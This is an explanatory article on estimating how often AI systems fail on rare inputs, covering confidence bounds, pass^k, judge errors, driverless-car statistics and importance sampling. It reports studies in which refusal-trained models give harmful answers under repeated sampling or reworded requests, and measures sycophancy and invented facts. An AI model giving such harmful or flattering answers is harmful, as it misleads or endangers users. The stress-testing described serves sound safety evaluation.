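# Measuring how often AI systems fail on rare inputs, compared with average benchmark scores

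## What is a rare-input failure rate, and how does it differ from a benchmark score?

Developers and buyers compare AI systems mostly by benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for marking the answers, and the score is usually the share of items a system gets right. A rare-input failure rate measures how often the system fails on kinds of request that make up a very small share of its use, such as questions about an unusual combination of medicines. An ordinary test set contains few or none of these requests, but a popular system receives a great many. According to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), test sets for language models (the text-generating systems behind chatbots) typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in public use process billions a day.

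### The definition

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, write the failure rate as

Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], for x drawn from D.

M is the model, which turns an input x into an output M(x). D is the input distribution, the population of inputs together with their frequencies. For a shop's chatbot, D might be all the messages that customers send in a year, with "where is my parcel?" counted as often as people ask it. C is the failure criterion, a rule that equals 1 when an output counts as a failure and 0 when it does not. The judge is the program, person or other model that applies this rule. The formula defines the failure rate as the probability that C equals 1 when the model runs on an input drawn at random from D.

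A different D or C gives a different rate for the same model, so "it fails once in 10,000 uses" means little until someone specifies both. Suppose a model fails on 40% of a rare kind of input that makes up 0.1% of use. Its failure rate is 40% when D contains only those inputs, but the same failures add just 0.04 percentage points to the failure rate over all use.

Wu and Hilton studied models that always pick the most likely next word, so a given input always produces the same output. Chatbots usually sample their answers with some randomness, so the same question can get a good answer one time and a bad one the next. Each input x then has a probability p(x) of producing a failure on any one query, which Jones and colleagues call the elicitation probability. The failure rate is the average of p(x) over D.

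### A benchmark score is an average too

A benchmark score has the same form, except that it counts successes and the test set takes the place of D. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) give an example in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*. Suppose a system succeeds 20% of the time on one task and 80% of the time on another, and three quarters of requests are for the first task and one quarter for the second. Its average success rate is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 35%, which is not its success rate on either task. If the two tasks were equally common, the same system would score 50%.

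Common items therefore dominate the score. In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) tested how much this matters by removing near-duplicate items from over-represented parts of existing benchmarks. Scores on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, changed substantially, often with statistical significance, while scores on BoolQ, a general reading test, stayed comparatively stable.

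An average can be very misleading. In a hypothetical example, two models serve the same users, and 0.1% of the inputs those users send are rare.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on ordinary inputs (99.9% of use) | 1% | 0.8% |
| Failure rate on rare inputs (0.1% of use) | 40% | 80% |
| Average accuracy | 98.96% | 99.12% |
| Rare-input failures per 10 million queries | 4,000 | 8,000 |

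Model B has the higher score and fails twice as often on rare inputs. Its advantage of 0.2 points on ordinary inputs counts 999 times for every time its disadvantage of 40 points counts once. A test of 1,000 items drawn at random from use would contain one rare input on average, and about 37% of such tests would contain none at all. (How many items a tester needs to pin down a small rate is a question of its own.)

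The ranking also depends on the mix of inputs. If rare inputs grew from 0.1% of use to a little over 0.5%, Model A would have the better average, though neither model had changed. Such a difference between the inputs in a test and the inputs in use is called a distribution shift. Wu and Hilton say very rare inputs matter because a shift can make them much more common, especially when an attacker chooses the shift.

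In medical imaging, this problem is called "hidden stratification". *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) credits the term to Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, and gives the example of a model with high overall accuracy that consistently misses a rare but aggressive subtype of cancer.

### Rare inputs and rare outputs

Failures can be rare for two reasons. The model may fail nearly every time on a few unusual inputs, or it may nearly always answer ordinary inputs correctly but give a bad answer once in several thousand samples. Both can produce the same overall failure rate. For example, the rate is 1 in 10,000 if the model always fails on one input in 10,000 and never on the others, or if it fails on every input in one of every 10,000 answers.

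Asking a system the same thousand questions repeatedly will eventually reveal bad answers that occur by chance, but it will never reveal failures on inputs outside that set. Trying again helps users who got a bad answer by chance, but not those whose input always fails.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, showed how many failures a test can miss when it collects only one answer per question. They used 313 harmful requests that a safe model should refuse, none of them worded to get round a refusal. When they collected one answer per request, choosing the most likely word at each step, the small open model Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. Repeated sampling also reversed the ranking of two models by the share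 of requests they answered harmfully.

Some of that jump could come from the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, then with 10,000 answers per request, it would flag at least one answer for about 63% of requests. But under the same procedure, the same judge flagged answers to only 17.9% of the requests given to another model, Olmo-3-7B. Unless the judge made many more mistakes on Llama's answers, false alarms explain only a minor part of the 74%.

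The two kinds of rarity also aren't sharply separate. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without changing its meaning. For one request, about spreading xenophobia, they estimated that Llama-3.1-8B would answer harmfully about once in eight million tries. For the worst rewording, they estimated 28%. A failure that is extremely rare with one phrasing may therefore be common with another phrasing that few people use.

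Average accuracy cannot distinguish a system that always fails on a tenth of its tasks and always succeeds on the rest from one that fails at random 10% of the time on every task, because both are 90% accurate. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* and therefore score consistency separately. They run each task several times, take its success rate p, and average (2p − 1)² over the tasks. The first system gets a consistency of 1, and the second gets 0.64.

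In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models simple questions, such as counting the mugs in a picture, and ran each question six times. About half of the models' shortfall in reliability came from steady failures, where a model got a question wrong all six times, and half from intermittent failures, where it got the question right between one and five times. The researchers had kept only questions that at least one model got wrong during development, so the even split may not hold for everyday use.

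### From one query to a whole deployment

A developer releasing a model cares less about any single query than about all the queries users will send. Jones and colleagues define three measures for a batch of n queries, all calculated from the per-query failure probabilities.

Worst-query risk is the largest p(x) in the batch. It is useful when an attacker may find the most effective query and keep using it. Behavior frequency is the share of queries whose p(x) exceeds a chosen threshold, so it measures how many queries routinely produce the failure. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers every query once. It is most useful when a single failure would be catastrophic.

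These measures can disagree sharply. Take two batches of 1,000 queries, each with half a failure expected on average:

| | One query fails half the time, the other 999 never | Every query fails on one answer in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 50% | 0.05% |
| Share of queries above a 10% threshold | 0.1% | 0% |
| Chance of at least one failure | 50% | 39% |

If every query has the same failure probability p and failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n queries is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at one in a million and a million queries a day, the expected number of failures is one a day, which is the point Angell and colleagues make about deployment at scale. The chance of at least one failure on a given day is 63%, so more than a third of days would pass without one. At 10 million queries a day, the chance is 99.995%.

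### Repeated attempts and long tasks

The same arithmetic underlies two scores that developers now report for agents, which are systems that use a language model to carry out tasks with software tools. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. It comes from code generation, where a programmer can run several attempts through automatic tests and keep one that works. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed. Pass^k suits customer service because an airline, for example, can't give a passenger several rebookings and ask which one is right.

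If attempts at a task are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 70% of attempts at rebooking a flight. Its pass@3 is about 97% and its pass^3 is 34.3%.

Testers don't know p, so they estimate it from n runs with c successes. Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k as the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. With five successes in six runs, 5 of the 15 possible groups of four contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^4 is 33%. Raising the observed success rate to the power k gives 48% instead, and Milletarì and Kundu show that this method overestimates pass^k on average.

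They also warn against computing pass^k from a benchmark's overall average. In their two-task example, the average success rate is 35%, and squaring it gives an estimated pass^2 of about 12%. Squaring each task's success rate before averaging gives 0.75 × 0.04 + 0.25 × 0.64 = 19%. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows more generally that when tasks differ in difficulty, the true pass^k is at least as high as the average raised to the power k. A large gap between the two suggests that failures cluster on particular tasks. For example, in Humanity's First Exam, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single attempts. If its errors were independent and evenly spread across tasks, about 70% of 16-attempt groups would contain no failures, but Kelly and colleagues measured 92.4%. Average accuracy and pass^k can also rank models differently, as *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) found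 on business tasks.

Small errors compound in the same way over long tasks. If a task needs N steps, and each step independently succeeds with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability p^N. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) notes that with 99% accuracy per step, this probability falls below one half at 69 steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to give the length of the longest task that a model completes with probability s, which is about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point to a benchmark score, but it increases the task length at which the model succeeds half the time from 69 steps to 693.

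Both papers treat this only as a baseline, since real errors are neither independent nor always fatal. Sinha and colleagues asked models to keep a simple running sum and planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. The more errors they planted, the more mistakes the models made later, although models that reason at length before answering did not show this effect. Recovering from errors, by contrast, reduces failures. In an illustrative model by Wang and colleagues, an agent enters an error state on 3% of steps, and each further step in that state carries a 5% chance of irreversible failure. About 10% of runs survive 100 steps without recovery, compared with about 60% if the agent has a 25% chance per step of correcting itself.

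### Frequency and severity

Because C is a yes-or-no rule, a failure rate counts a badly formatted date and a deleted database as one failure each, unless the tester writes the rule to cover only serious harm. To account for severity, Rabanser and colleagues separately measure how often an agent breaks a constraint and how bad the violations are, then multiply the two. They take this definition of risk from Kaplan and Garrick (1981).

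Multiplying the rate of violations by their severity doesn't distinguish frequent minor violations from rare grave ones. On their severity scale, a minor violation counts 0.25 and a grave one counts 1, so an agent with minor violations in 10% of tasks gets the same risk figure, 0.025, as an agent with grave violations in 2.5% of tasks. They also leave this safety score out of their overall reliability average because, they argue, averaging would hide the catastrophic harm an agent does in 1% of cases if it behaves safely in the other 99%.

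Whether Model A or Model B is better also depends on how much harm each failure does. Per 10 million queries, Model B produces about 20,000 fewer ordinary failures than Model A but 4,000 more failures on rare inputs. Model B is better if all failures are equally harmful, but Model A is better if a failure on a rare input does more than about five times as much harm as an ordinary one.

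## How many tests does it take to show that failures are rare?

The comparison of Model A and Model B used known failure rates. A real tester has to estimate these rates by running each model on a limited number of inputs, and needs more inputs when failures are rarer.

### A test with no failures

Suppose a tester draws n inputs independently from the input distribution and the model fails on none of them. The failure rate may still be above zero, because a model with failure rate p passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)^n. By convention, testers rule out any p that would make a clean result less than 5% likely. The largest p they can't rule out satisfies

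(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If n tests produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A tester who always uses this method will set the bound below the true rate at most 5% of the time. A thousand tests without a failure therefore support only the claim that the rate is below 0.3%, and a claim that it is below one in a million needs 3 million such tests. For 99% confidence, the bound rises to about 4.6/n. At 95% confidence, one failure during the test raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

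A model that only just meets its target will usually fail such a test. If its true failure rate is exactly one in a million, it has a 5% chance of completing 3 million tests without a failure. To have a 90% chance, it would need a true rate of about one in 28 million.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) examines how long a system will keep working after t hours without a failure. For a tester who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the paper gives the chance of surviving another s hours as t/(t + s), so the chance of surviving another t hours is one half. By the same reasoning, 1,000 queries without a failure justify only 50% confidence that the next 1,000 will also be free of failures. A tester with good reasons to expect a reliable system can claim more, but most of the support for that claim then comes from those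 reasons. In one of the paper's examples, a tester who wants to show a median time to failure of a million hours, but can run the system for only a thousand, essentially has to believe the million-hour figure before starting.

### Measuring the rate itself

An upper bound can be enough for a safety claim, but anyone who wants to compare two models needs an estimate of p. The share of failures in n tests has a standard error, or typical chance error, of √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p gives the relative standard error, which for small p is about

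1/√(np).

A system with failure rate p fails np times on average in n tests, and the precision of the estimated rate depends on how many failures the tester sees. Getting the relative error down to 10% takes about 100 failures, which means about a million tests at p = 0.0001. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) points out that it takes 10 million at p = 0.00001.

| Failure rate | Clean tests needed to claim "below this rate" | Tests needed to measure it with a 10% error |
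|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 100 million |

Comparing two models takes even more tests. Suppose one model fails once in 10,000 queries and another fails 20% less often. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at 95% confidence, a tester must give each model about 2.8 million queries. With a benchmark of 1,000 items, there is an 84% chance that neither model fails at all. Methods that steer tests towards likely failures can considerably reduce the number of queries needed, but they rely on additional assumptions.

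### When the formulas break down

Both formulas assume that the test items are independent. Suppose a tester makes 1,000 items by wording each of 100 questions in ten ways. If the ten wordings of a question always pass or fail together, the test has the equivalent of only 100 independent items, and zero failures supports an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate instead of 0.3%. If the results for different wordings of a question have a correlation of 0.5, the standard correction divides 1,000 by 1 + 9 × 0.5, which gives the equivalent of about 180 independent items and a bound of about 1.7%.

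Kim and colleagues found that a failure can have a narrow cause. They generated about 100,000 versions of each of nine school maths problems by changing the names and numbers. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. A tester who varied the names and totals but always kept the fraction at 1/2 could run thousands of versions and miss most of the failures.

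The formulas also assume that the model stays the same. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much harm it does. They argue that the only way to become confident in a repair is to run the repaired software for a long time without a failure. Applied strictly, this means every update to a language model resets the count of clean tests to zero. A developer may have good reason to think that an update changed little, but that requires evidence other than the old test results.

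Finally, the test inputs have to be a fair sample of the inputs the system receives in use. If they aren't, more tests only produce a more precise estimate of the wrong failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of operating systems, whose reliability differs greatly from one site to another.

### Mistakes by the judge

Even with a perfect sample, a judge's false alarms can far outnumber the real failures when failures are rare. Suppose a model fails on 0.01% of its outputs, and the judge catches every failure but also wrongly flags 0.5% of good outputs. In a million outputs there are 100 real failures and about 5,000 false alarms, so about 98% of the flags are false. The measured failure rate is 0.51%, roughly fifty times the true one, and running more tests does not correct it.

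The tester could subtract the false alarms, but to know the model's failure rate to within 10%, the tester must know the judge's false-alarm rate to within 0.001 percentage points. Measuring it that precisely takes about 50 million outputs that the tester already knows are good.

Having people recheck only the 5,100 flagged outputs takes much less work. This removes the false alarms if the people are reliable, but it can't recover failures that the judge missed. Suppose the judge missed 20 of the 100 failures. A random check of 10,000 of the 995,000 unflagged outputs would most likely find none of them. By the rule of three, finding none would show only that fewer than 0.03% of the unflagged outputs are failures, a limit three times the model's true failure rate.

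In most benchmarks, answers are graded against an answer key, which can be wrong. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, describe how scores usually level off at around 90–95%, and researchers then blame the remaining errors on faulty questions and move on to a harder benchmark. Developers then have little reason to fix whatever real failures remain.

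Vendrow and colleagues gave several models questions from 15 such benchmarks to find out how many of the remaining errors were real. They inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong, corrected wrong answer keys, and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. They removed 26 of the 300 questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and corrected the answer key for one other.

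Faulty questions caused 77% of the models' errors on SVAMP, a simpler maths set, but only 48% on GSM8K. About half of the GSM8K errors that people might have blamed on bad questions were therefore real mistakes by the models. Some of these mistakes followed a pattern. For example, when asked how many buses a school trip needed, a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly calculated the answer as exactly 737, then rounded it up to 738. It made the same mistake on 20% of the similar problems that the researchers wrote with prime numbers as answers.

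Even with a corrected answer key, a small test can't show that failures are very rare. The corrected GSM8K set has 274 questions, so a perfect score shows only that a model's failure rate is below about 1.1%. OpenAI's o1, one of the strongest models at the time, got two questions wrong at its highest effort setting, which is consistent with a failure rate from about 0.1% to 2.6%.

### Life-critical software

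Aerospace engineers faced the same problem decades ago, with much stricter targets. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system runs for 10 billion hours, on average, before it fails. Testers would wait about 1.1 million years to see one failure in a single copy, or about 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once. One failure would give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

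Engineers hoped to avoid this wait by extrapolating from debugging. A program fails less often as programmers fix its faults, and a statistical model can project that trend forward. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six programs. For one of them, the model projected that the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but testers would need about 340,000 years to find the last of those 23 bugs. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows so much because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. Each remaining fault takes longer to find, and fixing it reduces failures less. They cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

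Another hope was to combine several programs written by separate teams. If two programs each fail on one input in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both fail together on only one in a million. Testers could then support a one-in-a-million claim by testing each program a few thousand times. Both papers reject the assumption of independence. Littlewood and Strigini argue that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one program fail is more likely to make the other fail.

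Two programs that have trouble with the same inputs can fail together far more often than their separate failure rates suggest. Suppose each has a 50% chance of failing on any of the hardest 0.2% of inputs, whether or not the other fails, and never fails on the rest. Each then fails on one input in 1,000 overall. Multiplying those rates predicts that both will fail on one input in a million, but they both fail on one in 2,000, which is 500 times as often. A developer who adds a second language model to catch the first one's mistakes faces the same problem.

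A developer's track record also gives only limited evidence that its next product will be reliable. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method whose n earlier products all met their reliability targets. For someone who started with no opinion about the method, the chance that the next product also meets its target is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes and no failures, the next product still has a one-in-twelve chance of missing its target.

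Running enough tests is easier for language models than for flight software. A flight-control program may handle ten inputs a second, so a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over ten hours allows it to fail on only about three inputs in a quadrillion (10^15). A target of one failure in a million queries is far less demanding, and a developer can run millions of queries in parallel. But Butler and Finelli noted that checking answers often takes much longer than producing them. At one minute per answer, a person would need about 25 years of full-time work to check 3 million.

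### Driverless cars

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles driverless cars would need to drive to show how safe they are compared with American drivers, using national rates for 2013 and a 95% confidence level.

| Miles needed to | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million miles) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million miles) |
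|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than this, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure such a rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Detect a rate 20% lower, with 80% probability | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The first row is the rule of three applied to miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles at the time. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not show, before release, that the cars' death and injury rates were low enough.

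*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 mailing-list message by a safety researcher, objects that nobody judges a car by its mileage alone. Developers take many precautions before the first drive, so the miles should be judged by how much they add to the developers' existing confidence. The researcher still found strong claims hard to prove this way, as Littlewood and Strigini had.

Google's project became Waymo. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas. Waymo compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same places.

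| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The injury figure comes from about 180 Waymo crashes, so its relative error is only about 7%. The figure for serious crashes is much less precise because it corresponds to only about three crashes, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate. The true rate could plausibly be almost three times as high, but even then it would be about 85% below the human rate. Three crashes are enough to show an improvement here because the difference is so large. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 11 billion miles was for detecting a 20% improvement in a much rarer outcome.

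Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in both Los Angeles and Atlanta because it had none in either city, but only in Los Angeles had it driven far enough to show that its rate was below the human rate. It had driven 67 million miles there, so the rule of three puts its rate below 0.045 per million miles, well under the human rate of 0.15. In Atlanta it had driven only 8.6 million miles, which gives an upper bound of 0.35, above the human rate of 0.22. Cars that had serious crashes as often as human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of having none over that distance in Atlanta.

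*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a separate study from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas from 2021 to 2024. IIHS counted 64 Waymo crashes in about 50 million miles (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026), or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers according to Smart Cities Dive. The injury crash rate was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure. Results by city ranged from 76% lower in Phoenix to 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

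This result depends heavily on which crashes are counted. For most of the period, companies had to log even a scraped undercarriage as a crash, while human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read the description of each driverless-car crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They thought this likely for only 22% of the 736 crashes they examined across all companies. If the same share held for Waymo's driverless crashes, counting all of them would have given Waymo about 5.8 crashes per million miles, making it look worse than human drivers.

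Deaths are still too rare to compare Waymo's rate with that of human drivers, and Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to do so. It has driven 271.3 million miles, just short of the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated it would need even with no deaths. A single death would raise that requirement to about 435 million. A fleet with half the human death rate would need about 1.8 billion miles to have roughly an 80% chance of showing that it was safer. These figures use the national death rate, which includes freeways, while Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, where the human rate could be higher or lower.

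Waymo's figure for serious crashes includes deaths, but it covers only about three crashes, too few to show how much the death rate alone has changed. Waymo also has indirect evidence from simulations. It reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. How far this carries over to real roads depends on how realistic the simulations are, and on whether Waymo's cars get into kinds of fatal crash that human drivers don't.

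The mileage is also weaker evidence about Waymo's next software release than about its past service. The 271.3 million miles combine many releases because splitting them up would leave too few miles for each. Every new release starts with no miles of its own, so Waymo uses separate safety checks to decide whether to deploy it.

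## How can sampling be steered towards rare failures without losing the true rate?

Direct testing needs many tests because almost all outputs turn out fine. Testing on a distribution where failures are common would produce enough failures much sooner, but the failure rate in that test would be far above the model's true rate. Importance sampling recovers the true rate by giving less weight to failures whose frequency the test increased more.

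### Reweighting the results

Let P(x) be the probability of drawing x in the distribution the tester cares about, and let f(x) equal 1 if x is a failure and 0 if it is not. Here x can be an input, or one of the many answers a model might give to a fixed input. The failure rate is

p = Σ P(x) f(x).

Now take another distribution, Q, in which failures are more common. Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

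p = Σ Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x)] × f(x).

The right-hand side is an average over draws from Q, so the tester can estimate it by drawing n items from Q, giving each failure the weight P(x)/Q(x), adding up the weights and dividing by n. A failure that is a thousand times more likely under Q than under P gets a weight of 1/1,000.

Suppose the true rate is 0.00001, and Q raises the probability of every failure by the same factor, so that 20% of draws fail. Each failure has a weight of 0.00001/0.2 = 0.00005. In 500 draws, the tester sees about 100 failures and estimates the rate as 100 × 0.00005/500 = 0.00001. The number of failures typically varies by about 9 from one set of 500 draws to another, so the relative error is about 9%. Direct sampling would need about 12.5 million draws to be that precise.

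The tester needs only the ratio P(x)/Q(x) for each failure sampled, not the true failure rate p. The ideal Q would produce only failures, in proportion to their true frequencies. Every draw would then have a weight of exactly p, so a single draw would be enough to determine the rate. Building this Q requires already knowing p, so practical methods try to approximate it.

### How the estimate can go wrong

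In practice, altered distributions make some kinds of failure much more common than others. Suppose the failures in the example are of two kinds, A and B, each with a true rate of 0.000005. Q produces A in 20% of draws and B in 0.01%, so the weights are 0.000025 for A and 0.05 for B.

About 95% of the time, 500 draws will contain no B, and the estimate will be about 0.000005, half the true rate. If B comes up once, the estimate jumps to about 0.0001, ten times the true rate. These errors cancel out over many repetitions, but a tester who runs the test once will usually get a figure that is too low. The tester can't tell this from the results, because the relative error estimated from the 100 or so failures of kind A is still 9%.

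If Q can't produce B at all, no number of draws will find it. Testers can rule this out by taking some of their draws from the original distribution, P, a method called defensive sampling. If a tenth of the draws come from P, no weight can exceed 10, and the estimate is correct in the long run. But B would come up only once in about 2 million draws, so a test of 500 draws would still miss it.

False alarms by the judge can cause large errors in the other direction. In the first example, 80% of the draws are good outputs, and each has a weight of about 1.25, compared with 0.00005 for a failure. If the judge wrongly flags one good output among the 500 draws, the estimate rises by 1.25/500 = 0.0025, which is 250 times the true rate. The judge flags only about 100 outputs, so a person can check them all, starting with those that have the largest weights.

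### Rare answers to a fixed request

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a particular request. They directly tested 313 harmful requests on five open models whose developers had trained them to refuse.

| Model | Requests answered harmfully when the model always picks the likeliest next word | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples |
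|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B until the researchers had sampled about 1,000 answers per request, and to more requests after that. This pattern would arise if Llama had a small chance of giving a harmful answer on each of many requests, while Qwen had a larger chance on each of fewer requests.

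Sampling this way took more than 15 million answers. To reduce that number, Angell and colleagues altered a copy of each model to make it more likely to give harmful answers, and sampled from the copy. They weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. These probabilities can be calculated because a language model assigns a probability to each next word, and the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its words. If the copy gives a particular answer once in 1,000 tries and the original would give it once in 10 million, the answer's weight is 0.0001.

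Altering the copy more strongly makes it produce more harmful answers, but these are less like the original model's harmful answers, so the weights vary more and the estimate becomes noisier. The researchers also blended the copy with the original model to keep the two close. They tried a range of settings on a tenth of the requests, then used the best one on every request.

The resulting estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 direct samples but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

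The method also worked on questions that weren't requests for harm. The researchers used 20 leading questions to measure sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, and 20 to measure how often a model invents facts, including one about the mating habits of the Pacific tree octopus, which doesn't exist. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, which was rarer.

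These comparisons can't confirm the smallest estimates. If the true probability is one in 10,000, then 10,000 direct samples contain only one harmful answer on average, so the direct figure is very rough. The comparison for harmful requests also left out every request for which direct sampling found no harmful answer. For one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimate for Phi-4 was about five in a trillion, which is too small to check by direct sampling in practice.

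A further experiment with the reworded requests supported the larger estimates. For the gender request, the highest estimate among the 25 rewordings was 0.15%. That figure could be high partly by chance, because it is the highest of 25 noisy estimates. But when the researchers directly sampled 100 answers to each of 100 requests, the rewordings with the highest estimates produced many more failures.

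| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, original wording | Same requests, wording with the highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

The method requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers of commercial models usually lack. Angell and colleagues tested only single answers from models that don't reason at length before answering.

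### Failures that fine-tuning has suppressed

Developers often fine-tune a finished model, meaning they train it further, to remove a particular fault. If this works, the fault may become too rare to measure. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, give the example of a model that writes code to compare two secret passwords. A plain comparison can leak information through its running time, so the safe version takes the same time whatever the passwords are. Testing the model 2,000 times before fine-tuning and 2,000 times after typically produced no failures, so it couldn't show whether the training had helped. Direct sampling needed a few hundred thousand tests to show that it had.

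Reichherzer and colleagues make the failure common again by measuring how fine-tuning changed the model's word probabilities, then shifting them in the opposite direction. The parameter α sets the strength of this shift. The fine-tuned model is at α = −1, the original model is at α = 0, and higher values make the failure more frequent.

The researchers estimate the true rate by extrapolation. Over a range of α, the logarithm of the failure rate rises roughly in a straight line, so a tester can measure the rate where failures are common and follow the line back to the fine-tuned model. In the password example, they took 1,024 samples at α = 4.5 and found 124 failures, about 12%. Suppose, for illustration, that each step of 1 in α back towards the fine-tuned model divides the rate by five. The fine-tuned model is 5.5 steps away, so its estimated failure rate would be 0.12/5^5.5, or about 0.0017%.

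Finding the slope of a line normally takes measurements at several points, but this method needs only one. The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all the failing answers. If a small increase in α raises each of those probabilities by 10%, the failure rate also rises by 10%. When the percentages differ, the failure rate rises by their average, weighted by how common each failing answer is. The models' word probabilities show how fast each sampled failure becomes more likely as α rises, so averaging over the sampled failures gives the slope:

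slope of log P = average slope of log p(y) over the sampled failures y,

where P is the overall failure rate and p(y) is the probability of one failing answer.

The tester still has to choose an α at which failures are common but the line hasn't started to flatten. ALE does this by measuring how far the altered model's word probabilities have moved from the original's. This takes extra samples, but nobody has to judge them. On short pieces of code, ALE needed about 14,300 judged samples, compared with 56,100 for a version of importance sampling that used judged samples to choose its altered model. The total number of samples was similar, at 50,200 and 56,100. ALE therefore saves most when judging an answer takes more effort than producing it.

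Of 41 estimates for versions of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate found by direct sampling. The lowest rates were a few in 100,000. Estimates this imprecise can't be used to compare two similar models, but they can show whether fine-tuning cut a failure's rate tenfold.

ALE also reweights the same failures by importance sampling as a cross-check, and the results include real cases of the silent miss. The table shows some of the estimates for longer coding tasks. The task numbers come from a public catalogue of software weaknesses. "Coverage" is the share of failures found by direct sampling whose code also appeared among the altered model's failures. An estimate of 1 would match direct sampling.

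| Task and version | Rate from direct sampling | Coverage | Reweighting, relative to direct | Extrapolation, relative to direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-329, later version | 0.012% | 0% | 0.013 | 1.31 |
| CWE-502, later version | 0.010% | 0% | 11 | 0.86 |
| CWE-329, earlier version | 0.39% | 90% | 1.32 | 5.03 |
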